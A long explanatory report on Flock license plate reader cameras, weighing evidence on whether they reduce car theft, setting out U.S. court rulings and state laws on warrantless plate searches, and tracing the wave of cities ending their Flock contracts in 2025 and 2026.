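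The best evidence that cameras reduce crime is the 2026 study by Mourtgos and Adams. In the year after the cameras went live, vehicle thefts fell about 11% relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall by a similar amount. The researchers take this as a sign that the cameras caused the drop in thefts, since a general drop in crime would have reduced burglaries too.

That argument does not rule out a campaign against car theft as the cause of the fall. A new task force, for example, would also reduce car thefts and leave burglaries unchanged, and Mourtgos and Adams say that departments often buy cameras as part of such a push. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the fall was concentrated in places that had the most car theft beforehand. Cameras may well help most in those places, but thefts there were also the most likely to fall back from a peak.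 Flock supplied the installation data and says it neither paid for the research nor influenced its results.

### Denver without its cameras

Denver installed more than 100 Flock cameras in May 2024 and shut them off when its contract expired at the end of March 2026. In April 2026, 312 cars were stolen, 29% fewer than the 439 stolen in April 2025. Opponents took the drop as a sign that the cameras had made little difference, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026).

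But car thefts across Colorado fell by 39%, or 521 cars, over the same period. Subtracting Denver's thefts from the state total gives a rough comparison.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 439 | 312 | −29% |
| Rest of Colorado | about 900 | about 500 | about −44% |

If thefts in Denver had fallen as fast as in the rest of the state, the city would have had about 245 in April 2026. It had nearly 70 more. If anything, then, the figures that opponents cite suggest that the cameras helped.

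One month is too short to draw a conclusion, and Denver may have had less room to improve. Thefts at its airport, which count in the city's total, had already fallen from 734 in 2023 to 76 by early November 2025, according to Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025). In neighboring Aurora, thefts fell nearly 70% from 2022 to 2025, but the City of Aurora (2026) credits drones, patrols in high-crime areas and a looser policy on police chases as well as plate readers. A 2023 state law also increased the penalties for stealing cheaper cars.

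Supporters can also misread what happens after cameras are removed. In the Daily Wire article *What Happened When Flock Cameras Went Dark*, Stoll cites the killing of a man in El Cerrito, California, two days after the city took down its last cameras. That case does not show that cameras would have prevented or solved the killing, just as one arrest in a city with cameras does not show that they reduce crime.

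### How far each claim holds up

Plate readers clearly help solve some cases, and in the Brown investigation police used them to get from a witness's description to a name. The evidence that they raise clearance rates is much weaker. Charlotte's improvement disappeared under closer analysis, and the national clearance rate for vehicle theft began rising before the cameras were in use. An 11% reduction in vehicle theft is plausible, but that estimate rests mainly on one study. There is no good evidence that the cameras reduce violent crime overall.

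Results probably also vary between departments. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, reviewed the research and concluded that the effect of any police technology depends heavily on how a department uses it. An alert about a stolen car does little good if no officer is free to respond. Researchers could learn more by tracking thefts and clearances for a year or two in the cities now removing their cameras and comparing them with those in similar cities that kept theirs.

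## What courts and lawmakers have decided

In most of the United States, police can look up where a car has been without asking a judge. Whether that is legal depends mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures." If looking up a car's stored plate reads counts as a "search," police normally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find evidence of a crime. If it doesn't count as a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't prevent an officer from looking up a car out of curiosity.

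### Public roads and long-term tracking

A police action generally counts as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For cars, the basic precedent is *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed the car carrying it. The Supreme Court held that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements on public roads, since anyone could have watched him. The justices did not decide whether the same rule would apply to "dragnet type law enforcement practices."

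A second line of cases protects people from long-term tracking. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The majority ruled against the police because attaching the device was a physical trespass, which roadside cameras don't involve. But five justices indicated in separate opinions that tracking someone for that long could invade privacy by itself, even on public roads.

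The Court adopted that idea for phones in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used, with about 101 location points a day. The Court required a warrant because the records were detailed enough to reveal nearly everywhere he had gone. It also said its ruling did not call conventional camera-based tools into question. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* emphasizes this point.

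In 2021, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states applied *Carpenter* to cameras. Baltimore police had hired planes to photograph most of the city during the day and kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, and the planes could not follow anyone overnight. The court still ruled against the program because police could combine the dots with other information to work out who people were and where they went. Police may therefore need a warrant even when their record of someone's movements has gaps.

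The Supreme Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a robber had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene. The case concerned only a few hours of records, while *Carpenter* had concerned days or months, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The justices held that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data, "even though for only a limited period of time," as quoted in Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). They rejected the lower court's reasoning that Chatrie gave up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. Police will generally need a warrant for such data, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access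 to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*.

*Chatrie* was not about license plates, but it weakened two common defenses of plate searches: that they cover a short period and that a private company holds the data. Police can still argue that a plate reader photographs only what anyone standing by the road could see.

### United States v. Kyle

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, was parked beside a highway when a Mazda SUV with a California plate drove past. He pulled out to follow it and searched for the plate in Flock's database. He typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons.

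Judge Sara Hill of the Northern District of Oklahoma found that "all Alaniz knew was that the vehicle had a California license plate" when he ran the search, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, instead reports that Alaniz saw the car change lanes without signaling before he ran the search, which would make his first reason true. The judge's own words are better evidence, and they rule out that he had already seen a traffic violation.

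The search returned more than 50 sightings of the Mazda in several states over a month. Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, citing the lane change. He kept looking through the camera records while he questioned her about her travels, which let him check her answers. He then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

On October 1, Hill ruled that the Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026), she suppressed both the plate reads and everything Alaniz had found in the car, so prosecutors cannot use any of it at trial. Courts throw out evidence, like the drugs in this case, that police found by exploiting an illegal search. Without the drugs, prosecutors may have little evidence of drug trafficking.

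Hill answered the argument about public roads by pointing out that phones also travel through public places in plain view, yet the Supreme Court protects records of where they have been. She added that a friend might mention seeing your car near a store last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a 30-day log of the car's movements, with photographs, and offer to share it with police across the country.

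She conceded that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's. But she objected that the system collects information about every passing car and delivers it to police on demand, and called it "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance." In her view, the cameras become a constitutional problem when police can passively catalog someone's movements over a long period and use that record for any purpose.

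The facts of this case made it appealing to privacy advocates. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still face long odds* (2026) describes the basis for the search as a hunch at best, and probably closer to idle curiosity. But if a month-long lookup is a search, a detective with a much better reason normally needs a warrant too, although that reason would help persuade a judge to grant it.

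Hill did not order anyone to take down cameras. Her reasoning also seems not to apply to most hot-list alerts, because they do not use a car's history.

A Flock spokesperson said the ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and that the company expected an appeal to overturn it. As of October 7, Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal.

Flock is right that state and federal courts have sided with police almost every time. But most of those decisions came before *Chatrie*, so they are a weaker guide to what appeals courts will do now. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest the cameras are unconstitutional. A Virginia state court had ruled against the police before Hill did, in *Bell*, which Flock's own paper cites. An Oklahoma state court suppressed plate reader evidence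 in 2024, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). In it, Representative Tom Gann argues that state law already prohibits scanning every passing car.

### Rulings for the police

A few weeks before *Kyle*, Judge Virginia Phillips of the Central District of California reached the opposite result in *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings searched the Flock cameras of Culver City and Carson and obtained four photographs from each city. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, wrote in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (2026) that *Riley* was the first ruling on Flock he knew of since *Chatrie*.

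Phillips wrote that the photographs could not show the complete routes of the suspect's cars or reveal his family, political or religious ties. The passages Kerr quotes repeatedly refer to the data "in this case," so they are narrower than the rule some coverage describes, that police never need a warrant to search Flock. A judge could accept all of her reasoning and still require a warrant for records of 50 sightings in several states.

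In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected *Kyle* more directly. A man charged with taking a minor across state lines for sex had relied on Hill's opinion in asking Lewis to suppress plate reader evidence. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis found the opinion unpersuasive. He cited the older rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, and described each read as a snapshot of a car at one moment. Hill had compared a growing camera network to a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis replied that a court must rule on existing facts and not speculate about what Flock might become.

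### The Norfolk lawsuit

Kyle and Riley were defendants trying to keep evidence out of court. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington are drivers who are not suspected of any crime. They sued Norfolk, Virginia, in 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice, objecting to the city recording their movements at all. Norfolk police had never searched for their plates outside the lawsuit.

The city had 176 Flock cameras at 75 locations and had access to 43 owned by others. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the city's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The two sides disputed these counts because they include some duplicates and omit pictures in which the software could not read the whole plate.

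On January 27, 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. He first rejected Norfolk's argument that the drivers could not sue because police had never looked them up, finding it enough that their cars had been photographed and the pictures stored. This part of the ruling matters to other opponents of the cameras because drivers usually have no way to know whether police have searched for them.

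But Davis found that the cameras did not capture the whole of the drivers' movements. They covered a very small part of the city's roads, and on days with several reads, full plate matches were an average of 45 to 50 minutes apart. He agreed with other judges that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but wrote that in Norfolk the answer was "not today." In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio had called a similar question close and difficult.

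The drivers' lawyers announced an appeal the same day, in Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026). Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13, and Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) followed a week later in support of the drivers. In October the case was still before the Fourth Circuit, the court that ruled against Baltimore's planes. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that the court can now take account of *Chatrie*, which Davis could not.

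### Where the judges disagree

The number of records explains some of the results, but not why Kyle won and the Norfolk drivers lost. Eight photographs were too few in *Riley*, and Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough For A 'Carpenter' Violation* (2024) covers a Virginia case in which three Flock hits were too few.

| Whose movements | Records | Period | Average per day | Did the court find a search? |
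|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | Nearly 13,000 phone locations | 127 days | 101 | Yes |
| Schmidt | About 475 photographs | 4.5 months | 3.5 | No |
| Arrington | About 325 photographs | 4.5 months | 2.4 | No |
| Kyle | More than 50 sightings | About a month | 1.7 | Yes |
| Riley | 8 photographs | Two investigations | Not reported | No |

Cameras photographed Schmidt about twice as often per day as they sighted Kyle. Norfolk's cameras fully matched each driver's plate two to three times on an average day, and the city keeps reads for 21 days, so a search for either car would have returned roughly 42 to 63 reads, about as many as Alaniz got.

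The cases also differ in other ways. Kyle's reads came from several states, while Norfolk's came from a single city. Alaniz looked at Kyle's reads, but Norfolk police never searched for the two drivers. Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie* and might see the same evidence differently today.

The judges also differed in focus, as Phillips and Davis looked mainly at how much the plate reads revealed about the person in the case, while Hill gave more weight to what the whole system lets police do to anyone. If Phillips and Davis's approach prevails, most plate searches will stay legal until camera networks become much denser, and judges will have to keep measuring that density. If Hill's approach prevails, police will need warrants for many searches that they now run in seconds.

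Kerr expects courts to move toward treating the use of plate readers on public roads as either always a search or never one. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he says most people will want a rule somewhere in between, but judges will struggle to define it. If the need for a warrant depended on how many cameras a town had, police could stay just under the limit. A rule against combining reads from different cameras would be hard to apply because a detective's job is to put facts together.

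His first objection is especially strong for a shared network. Norfolk had 176 cameras, but an officer using the national lookup can search tens of thousands, so a limit on each town's cameras would do little to restrict those searches.

### Who has to follow these rulings

None of these trial court decisions binds another judge. Other Oklahoma judges can disagree with Hill, as Lewis was free to do in Alabama. The Tulsa sheriff's office can keep running warrantless searches, but prosecutors now risk losing the evidence if a judge finds Hill's reasoning persuasive.

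A federal appeals court's decision binds all the federal trial courts in its region. By autumn 2026, several had cases on plate readers.

| Appeals court | States it covers include | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | Virginia, Maryland, North Carolina | The Norfolk lawsuit, on appeal |
| Fifth Circuit | Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi | Heard arguments in early October 2026 |
| Seventh Circuit | Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin | A challenge to plate readers in Illinois |
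| Eleventh Circuit | Georgia, Florida, Alabama | *United States v. Slaybaugh*, argued July 29, 2026 |

The Illinois case was before the court in September (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate reader cameras*). The Eleventh Circuit had not ruled by mid-September, and probably still had not by late November, because Lewis would have had to follow its decision. An appeal in *Kyle* would go to the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and five other states.

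If these courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case. Until it rules, a search could require a warrant in Texas but not in Georgia, even if officers in both states use the same software to look up the same car.

State courts must follow the Supreme Court's Fourth Amendment rulings, but not those of lower federal courts. They can also find stronger protection in their own constitutions. So far this has not helped the cameras' opponents much. The day after *Kyle*, a California judge dismissed a suit claiming San Jose's cameras violate the state constitution. Flock's paper cites *State v. Simonson*, in which a Washington appeals court rejected a comparison between plate readers and phone tracking.

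Even when a search violates a defendant's privacy rights, courts often admit the evidence if police reasonably relied on a warrant, a statute or binding precedent when they gathered it. The trial judge in *Chatrie* refused to suppress the location data because the police had relied on a warrant. Alaniz had no warrant, which makes the exception harder to use, but an appeals court could still consider whether he was entitled to rely on earlier rulings.

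### What state laws change in a search

Legislators can act before the courts do, and Virginia's law, in force since July 1, 2025, is one of the most complete. Under it, Norfolk police now keep most reads for 21 days instead of 30 and share them only with other agencies in the state. The law also limits searches to certain purposes, such as missing-person cases and criminal investigations where police reasonably suspect someone has committed a crime. A Virginia deputy who did what Alaniz did would break that rule.

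Davis noted a gap in the Virginia law. An officer can download plate reads from Flock before the 21 days are up, and the department can then keep them much longer.

California law lets an agency share plate data only with another "public agency," according to California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 274* (2025), and defines that term to cover the state and its local governments. The resulting ban on sharing outside the state is at issue in the El Cajon suit. California has no general limit on how long local police can keep plate reads. Lawmakers passed a 60-day limit in SB 274, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, arguing that police working on cold cases may not learn that they need a read until after 60 days.

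On August 31, 2026, Florida transportation officials ordered local police to remove plate readers from land along state highways within 30 days, citing privacy, misuse and the rapid spread of the technology, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days, DeSantis orders* (2026). The order came from Governor Ron DeSantis's administration, not the legislature. It applies to every brand of plate reader but not to cameras on city and county streets.

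In an ordinary case, a detective enters the license plate of a suspected burglar's car to find out where it has been for the past month.

| Rule | What changes for the detective |
|---|---|
| Virginia's 2025 law | He sees at most 21 days of reads and needs an approved purpose. A detective from another state sees none of Virginia's reads. |
| California's sharing law | Nothing changes if he works in California. A detective elsewhere sees no reads from California cameras. |
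| Illinois's ban on immigration searches | Nothing changes, because he is investigating a burglary. |
| Florida's highway order | He runs the same search but finds fewer reads from state roads. |
| A warrant rule based on *Kyle* | He must persuade a judge before he searches. |

The four state measures limit what detectives can find or why they can search, but none requires them to get permission. In most cases, detectives still decide whether their own searches qualify. An older New Hampshire law goes much further by requiring police to delete each plate read within three minutes unless it matches a hot list, so they have no history to search.

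### Congress

Congress could set one rule for the whole country, as it did when it required state and local police to get a court order for wiretaps. Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, have proposed separate bills on the cameras. The two seldom agree, so their interest suggests the issue does not divide neatly by party. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject in late September 2026.

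The federal government also filed a statement supporting Norfolk in the drivers' lawsuit. The executive branch, whose own agents benefit from local plate data, would therefore probably oppose a strict federal law.

### What police and Flock object to

Flock argues that its cameras observe only what is public, like an officer on a street corner, who can write down every plate he sees without a warrant. States require drivers to display plates so that other people can identify their cars. Flock also says a plate reader records little compared with a phone, which goes indoors with its owner.

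This argument is persuasive for one read by one camera, but less so for a month of reads from thousands of cameras, because no police department could afford to post an officer at each of those corners and keep all of their notes. Drivers did not have to worry about that kind of observation when *Knotts* was decided.

Police have a more practical objection to a warrant rule. They often use plate searches to develop probable cause, so if they need probable cause before they can search, they may never get started. The rule would be manageable when detectives already have a suspect and a plate, but harder when a witness remembers only a blue pickup, since a search for every blue pickup near a burglary mostly returns innocent people's trucks. That kind of search closely resembles a geofence warrant, and the Supreme Court sent the question of whether the one in Chatrie was reasonable back to the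 lower court.

Police could probably get a warrant in the most serious cases. The witness's tip in the Brown University case might well have been enough for one. A warrant requirement would more likely end searches in minor cases, where an officer would not think the paperwork worth the trouble. Experts told Smalley that the technology would be significantly less valuable to police if they needed warrants for long histories.

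Limits on sharing protect Virginia drivers from searches under other states' laws, but they also make it harder for police to track suspects who cross state lines. A North Carolina detective following a car thief to Norfolk can no longer search that city's cameras himself, even though the state border is less than an hour's drive away.

A compromise would let police search the most recent few days of records without a warrant but require one for anything older. Officers could still look for a car that had just left a crime scene, but they would have to justify searching a month of a person's movements. Judges would have trouble defending any particular number of days on constitutional grounds, which is Kerr's point about the missing middle ground. Legislators could choose a cutoff for warrants without showing that the Constitution requires it, just as Virginia's lawmakers did when they set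 a 21-day retention period.

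## How cities ended their contracts

A city can get rid of its plate readers by ending its contract, without waiting for a judge or a legislature. Nearly 300 local governments have ended their contracts since the start of 2025, most of them since the start of August 2026.

### From complaint to vote

Flagstaff, Arizona, tried to fix its camera program before ending it. After residents complained, the city tightened its sharing rules and cut its retention period from 30 days to 14, and the council then held a hearing on its 36 cameras, according to *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026). Mayor Becky Daggett, who once had high hopes for the cameras, said "community outrage" had made it clear that residents would not accept them, according to *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026).

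Many contract terminations begin with a petition or a records request. In Scarsdale, New York, more than 400 residents signed a petition before the village terminated its contract in August 2025 (King, 2025, *Public Interest Law Firm Applauds Westchester County Village*). According to EFF, an audit in Austin, Texas, found that the contract let Flock keep data longer than the city council permitted. A coalition of more than 30 groups then stopped the renewal.

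Some places suspend the cameras before ending the contract. Bastrop, Texas, ordered its cameras covered a week before the council voted not to renew, according to the Institute for Justice's database of contract endings (2026). In Gadsden County, Florida, the sheriff suspended the program and county commissioners later ended the contract. A suspension is easier to reverse because the contract is still in force and the cameras are usually still on their poles.

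Councils do not always make the final decision to end a contract. The police chief made it in Arvada, Colorado, and the sheriff made it in El Paso County, Colorado. Counting only council votes therefore misses many contracts that ended.

The Institute for Justice lists 30 Flock contracts that governments decided to end between October 1 and 22, 2026. They terminated 21 early, chose to let seven expire and cut the funding for two.

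### Notice, shutdown and removal

The time between a city's decision to end its contract and the actual end date varies a lot. The Kingston figures below come from SamSearch's *Local Agencies Terminate Flock Safety ALPR Contracts*, and the rest come from the Institute for Justice.

| Place | Contract terms | How it left |
|---|---|---|
| Kingston | Two years, $12,300 for two cameras | Let the contract expire in September 2026 |
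| Manvel, Texas | 30 days' notice | Cut the funding and gave notice |
| Midland, Texas | 60 days' notice | Voted to terminate early |
| Frankfort, Kentucky | Expires January 2027 | Voted not to renew |
| Richmond, Virginia | Expires July 2027 | Mayor announced it would not renew |

Kingston paid about $3,075 per camera per year. Its city manager called the decision "purely financial" and said the benefits did not justify the cost.

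Letting a contract expire avoids a dispute over early termination, but the cameras may keep recording for months. Richmond announced its decision in October 2026, nine months before its contract ends. In Pittsboro, North Carolina, Mayor Kyle Shipp proposed keeping the existing cameras until the contract ended in January 2027, with no new cameras or wider sharing unless the town board approved. The board rejected the proposal 4–1, Chapelboro reported.

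A city can also shut its cameras off before the contract ends. Councilors in South Portland, Maine, voted in June to disable all seven of theirs immediately (Richie, 2026, *South Portland will stop using Flock cameras*). Union Township, Ohio, and Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, covered their cameras with bags until the cameras were taken down. A bag stops a camera from photographing cars regardless of its software settings, and residents can see the bag.

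Removal can be slow because Flock installs and maintains the equipment. Plymouth, Minnesota, canceled its contract after police surrounded Joel Feder, the car reviewer whose plate had set off a false alert. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reported that a month later, Flock still would not say when it would remove the cameras, and the police chief had them unplugged. Feder has a grievance against Flock, but other outlets reported similar problems. *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* (Charles, 2026) described cameras that stayed active after cancellations in Plymouth and in Dayton, Minnesota. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service* (Hughes, 2026) reported on November 3 that police departments were unplugging cameras or taking them down themselves.

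A backlog could explain why some deactivated cameras stayed on their poles, since Flock's crews had to deal with dozens of departing customers a month. It does less to explain why others were still active, because cameras can be deactivated before a contract ends. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had all of its cameras deactivated even though its contract runs into 2027. Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026), citing The Drive, reports that Flock put cameras back up in another city that had canceled, which a backlog would not explain.

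The last step is deleting the data. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted to remove its cameras and purge their data. If a city does nothing, its plate reads should still disappear when the retention period ends, except for any that police have already downloaded. In older contracts, Flock's default license to share an agency's data was "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free," and Boston police demanded changes to their agreement, Gioino reported. A perpetual license could outlast the contract, so a city leaving under those terms has good reason to get the deletion confirmed in writing.

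### How many governments have left

The counts differ widely because they cover different periods and different kinds of decisions.

The most quoted figures come from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. By late August 2026 it had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 165 in 2026, 90 of those in August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). But Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* combines terminations, suspensions and non-renewals, so some of the cities on it could turn their cameras back on. Its dates are for votes, announcements or news reports, not shutdowns.

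The latest figure is the Institute for Justice's 284 local governments as of October 22, 2026. That list is longer than Secure Justice's only because it includes two more very busy months, since it leaves out places that just paused their cameras or changed supplier. It covers every brand of plate reader, although nearly all the recent entries are for Flock. It has at least one duplicate, the city of Newburgh, New York, which appears under both September and October.

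| Who counted | Period | Count | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | June 2025 to June 2026 | Over 55 | Municipalities that canceled or refused to start |
| Washington Examiner | January to early August 2026 | About 23 | City councils that voted to cancel, reject or deactivate |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Contract endings only, any brand |

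The ACLU's figure appears in ACLU's *Resolution to End [Municipality Name]'s Relationship with Flock Safety* (2026), a template for local councils. The lowest count looks doubtful because Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) has 23 states in its headline but about 23 city councils in its text, and one may be a mistake for the other. Secure Justice's figures imply that 75 contracts ended from January to July.

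Reports of how fast the number of contract endings rose are easier to reconcile. TechSpot reported a fourfold increase from July to August, while Chemello (2026), in *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts*, reported a tenfold increase within a couple of months. If August's 90 endings were four times July's, July had about 22. That leaves about 53 for January to June, or about nine a month, which is a tenth of August's total.

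### Ten new customers for every one lost

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in late August that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about 10 to one in 2026. Flock did not disclose how many new customers it had, according to TechSpot, so outsiders cannot check the ratio.

If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 endings that Secure Justice had counted for the year, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, or roughly 200 a month. Fortune wrote in March that Flock was active in more than 5,000 cities, so growth at that rate would have taken it past 6,000 by August. Flock would probably have mentioned this, since it was under attack for losing customers, but in August it still said "more than 5,000" communities.

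Flock may have meant only contracts that expired, but most cities on the October list terminated early. If expired and defunded contracts made up the same 30% of endings all year, there were about 50 of them by late August, and a ratio of 10 to one would mean about 500 new customers. That number is much easier to believe, but the ratio would then exclude most of the cities that ended their contracts.

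Even if the ratio of customers gained to customers lost is accurate, it doesn't account for how many cameras each customer has. El Paso, Texas, shut down a 150-camera system in September. If 10 villages signed up with four cameras each, Flock could report 10 customers gained for one lost, even though it had replaced only 40 of the 150 cameras. The ratio also covers only the months up to late August, so it leaves out most of the contracts that ended after the summer's news.

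### Why so many left at once

Flock's first burst of national attention was mostly about doorbell cameras rather than license plates. In October 2025, Flock announced a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, that would let police use Flock's software to ask residents for video. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party, a separate feature that looks for lost dogs by scanning footage from participating homes. Many viewers found it creepy and saw that the same method could find people.

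Ring and Flock soon canceled their partnership. Ring told Gioino that the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected. That may be true, but the timing suggests the backlash at least made the decision easier. Ring also said that the integration had never gone live and that no videos had been shared. Its founder, Jamie Siminoff, said the public had misunderstood a voluntary feature. Flock said it had not known the ad was coming.

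The Ring affair made Flock better known, but it cannot explain what happened in August. By early March, Fortune had counted at least 30 cities that had canceled since the start of 2025, and the pace stayed at about nine a month until the summer. Those cities often canceled over immigration enforcement and data sharing. Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract after Flock told it that out-of-state agencies had been able to search the city's data.

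The surge in cancellations came right after The Washington Post's August 2 investigation of officers who had used the cameras to stalk women. Several governments cited misuse. Sterling, Illinois, ended its contract because of what it saw as growing misuse nationwide, and Chesterton, Indiana, ended its program after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal. Others had local complaints about Flock itself. Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract after the company's representatives missed a meeting.

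In June, the ACLU published a template that any council can fill in with its own name and vote on. EFF found that successful campaigns in 2025 had started with documented harms instead of abstract privacy principles. It quoted a commissioner in Hays County, Texas, who said her vote was "more about the company's practices versus the technology." By late August, a camera plan in the small town of Fryeburg, Maine, had brought the police chief a week of calls and emails, according to *This Maine town shows how Flock camera opposition has gone national* (O'Connor, 2026).

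The opposition came from the right as well as the left. Charles's report on the Minnesota cameras ran on Townhall, a conservative site, and the Institute for Justice is libertarian. Rankin (2026), in *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, found that candidates of both parties attacked the cameras. Wisconsin's candidates for governor wanted to limit them, Pennsylvania's said they supported a ban, and a Florida Senate candidate sold merchandise opposing them. Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026) described the cameras and data centers as targets of wider anger about AI.

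The election probably hurried some councils. When Asheville, North Carolina, voted to end its contract "immediately," Vice Mayor Antanette Mosley, who was running for reelection, said she shared residents' concerns but that the decision felt "deeply political," according to Walton (2026).

Some cities left Flock because of state orders. In Texas, the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding plate readers. Plano then disabled its cameras, and Hewitt ended its contract because it had lost the funding. In Florida, Panama City and Live Oak ended their contracts after the state ordered cameras removed from its highway land. Neither order required cities to give up plate readers altogether. EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) points out that Texas police can still buy them with local, federal or private money.

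### What the public thinks

A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 38% of respondents supported the cameras, 47% opposed them, and 15% took neither side.

League City, a Houston suburb with 55 cameras, got almost the same result on November 3. Unofficial returns showed 25,436 votes against the cameras and 21,673 in favor, or 54% to 46%, according to *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026). *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026) reported that League City was the first Texas city to hold such a vote. The ballot asked whether police should keep using plate readers at fixed locations on public roads, without naming a brand, so switching to another company's roadside cameras would go against the result.

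The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to act on it by removing or covering the cameras within 72 hours of certification. *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) confirmed the next day that the city was moving to end the program. The mayor ordered the cameras covered immediately rather than wait for certification, according to *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers, but the Mayor Wanted Them Covered* (Manney, 2026).

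York, Maine, voted the same day on whether to ban the town's four cameras, and EFF's *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (2026) lists York among the places that rejected the cameras. Police had argued that the cameras helped with criminal investigations and missing-person cases, according to The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*.

Strict rules did not calm the opposition in York. Its policy already gave outside agencies no direct access, required a supervisor to approve their requests, limited retention to 21 days and called for monthly audits, according to Cunningham Security's *Flock Cameras in Maine* (2026). These rules are stricter than many of the safeguards Flock announced in August.

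Accounts of the November votes tend to exaggerate. EFF wrote that voters had "overwhelmingly" rejected the technology, though only 54% voted against it. Wilkins described many referendums across the country, but EFF, which had every reason to list more victories, mentioned "a couple" of communities. Officials still made most of the decisions. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off the city's Flock cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

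### Leaving Flock but keeping plate readers

Some cities ended their Flock contracts but kept using license plate readers. Denver moved to Axon, a police supplier best known for Tasers. EFF reported that Austin police still use plate readers through an Axon contract. Falmouth, Maine, is also switching to Axon.

Switching to another vendor makes sense for a city that objects to Flock's conduct, as the commissioner in Hays County did. It does much less for a resident who objects to police storing the movements of people they don't suspect of a crime.

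Other councils rejected the technology itself. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and turned down a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, voted against Motorola plate readers three days before its Flock contract expired. El Paso barred city officials from installing cameras without council approval.

Even those decisions may not last. The blog Breached.Company argues that a new council or a well-timed crime story could bring the cameras back, and that only state laws such as New Hampshire's provide lasting limits. It seems right about the contracts, since Flock says it is ready to work again with any city that left.

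### Places that kept or added cameras

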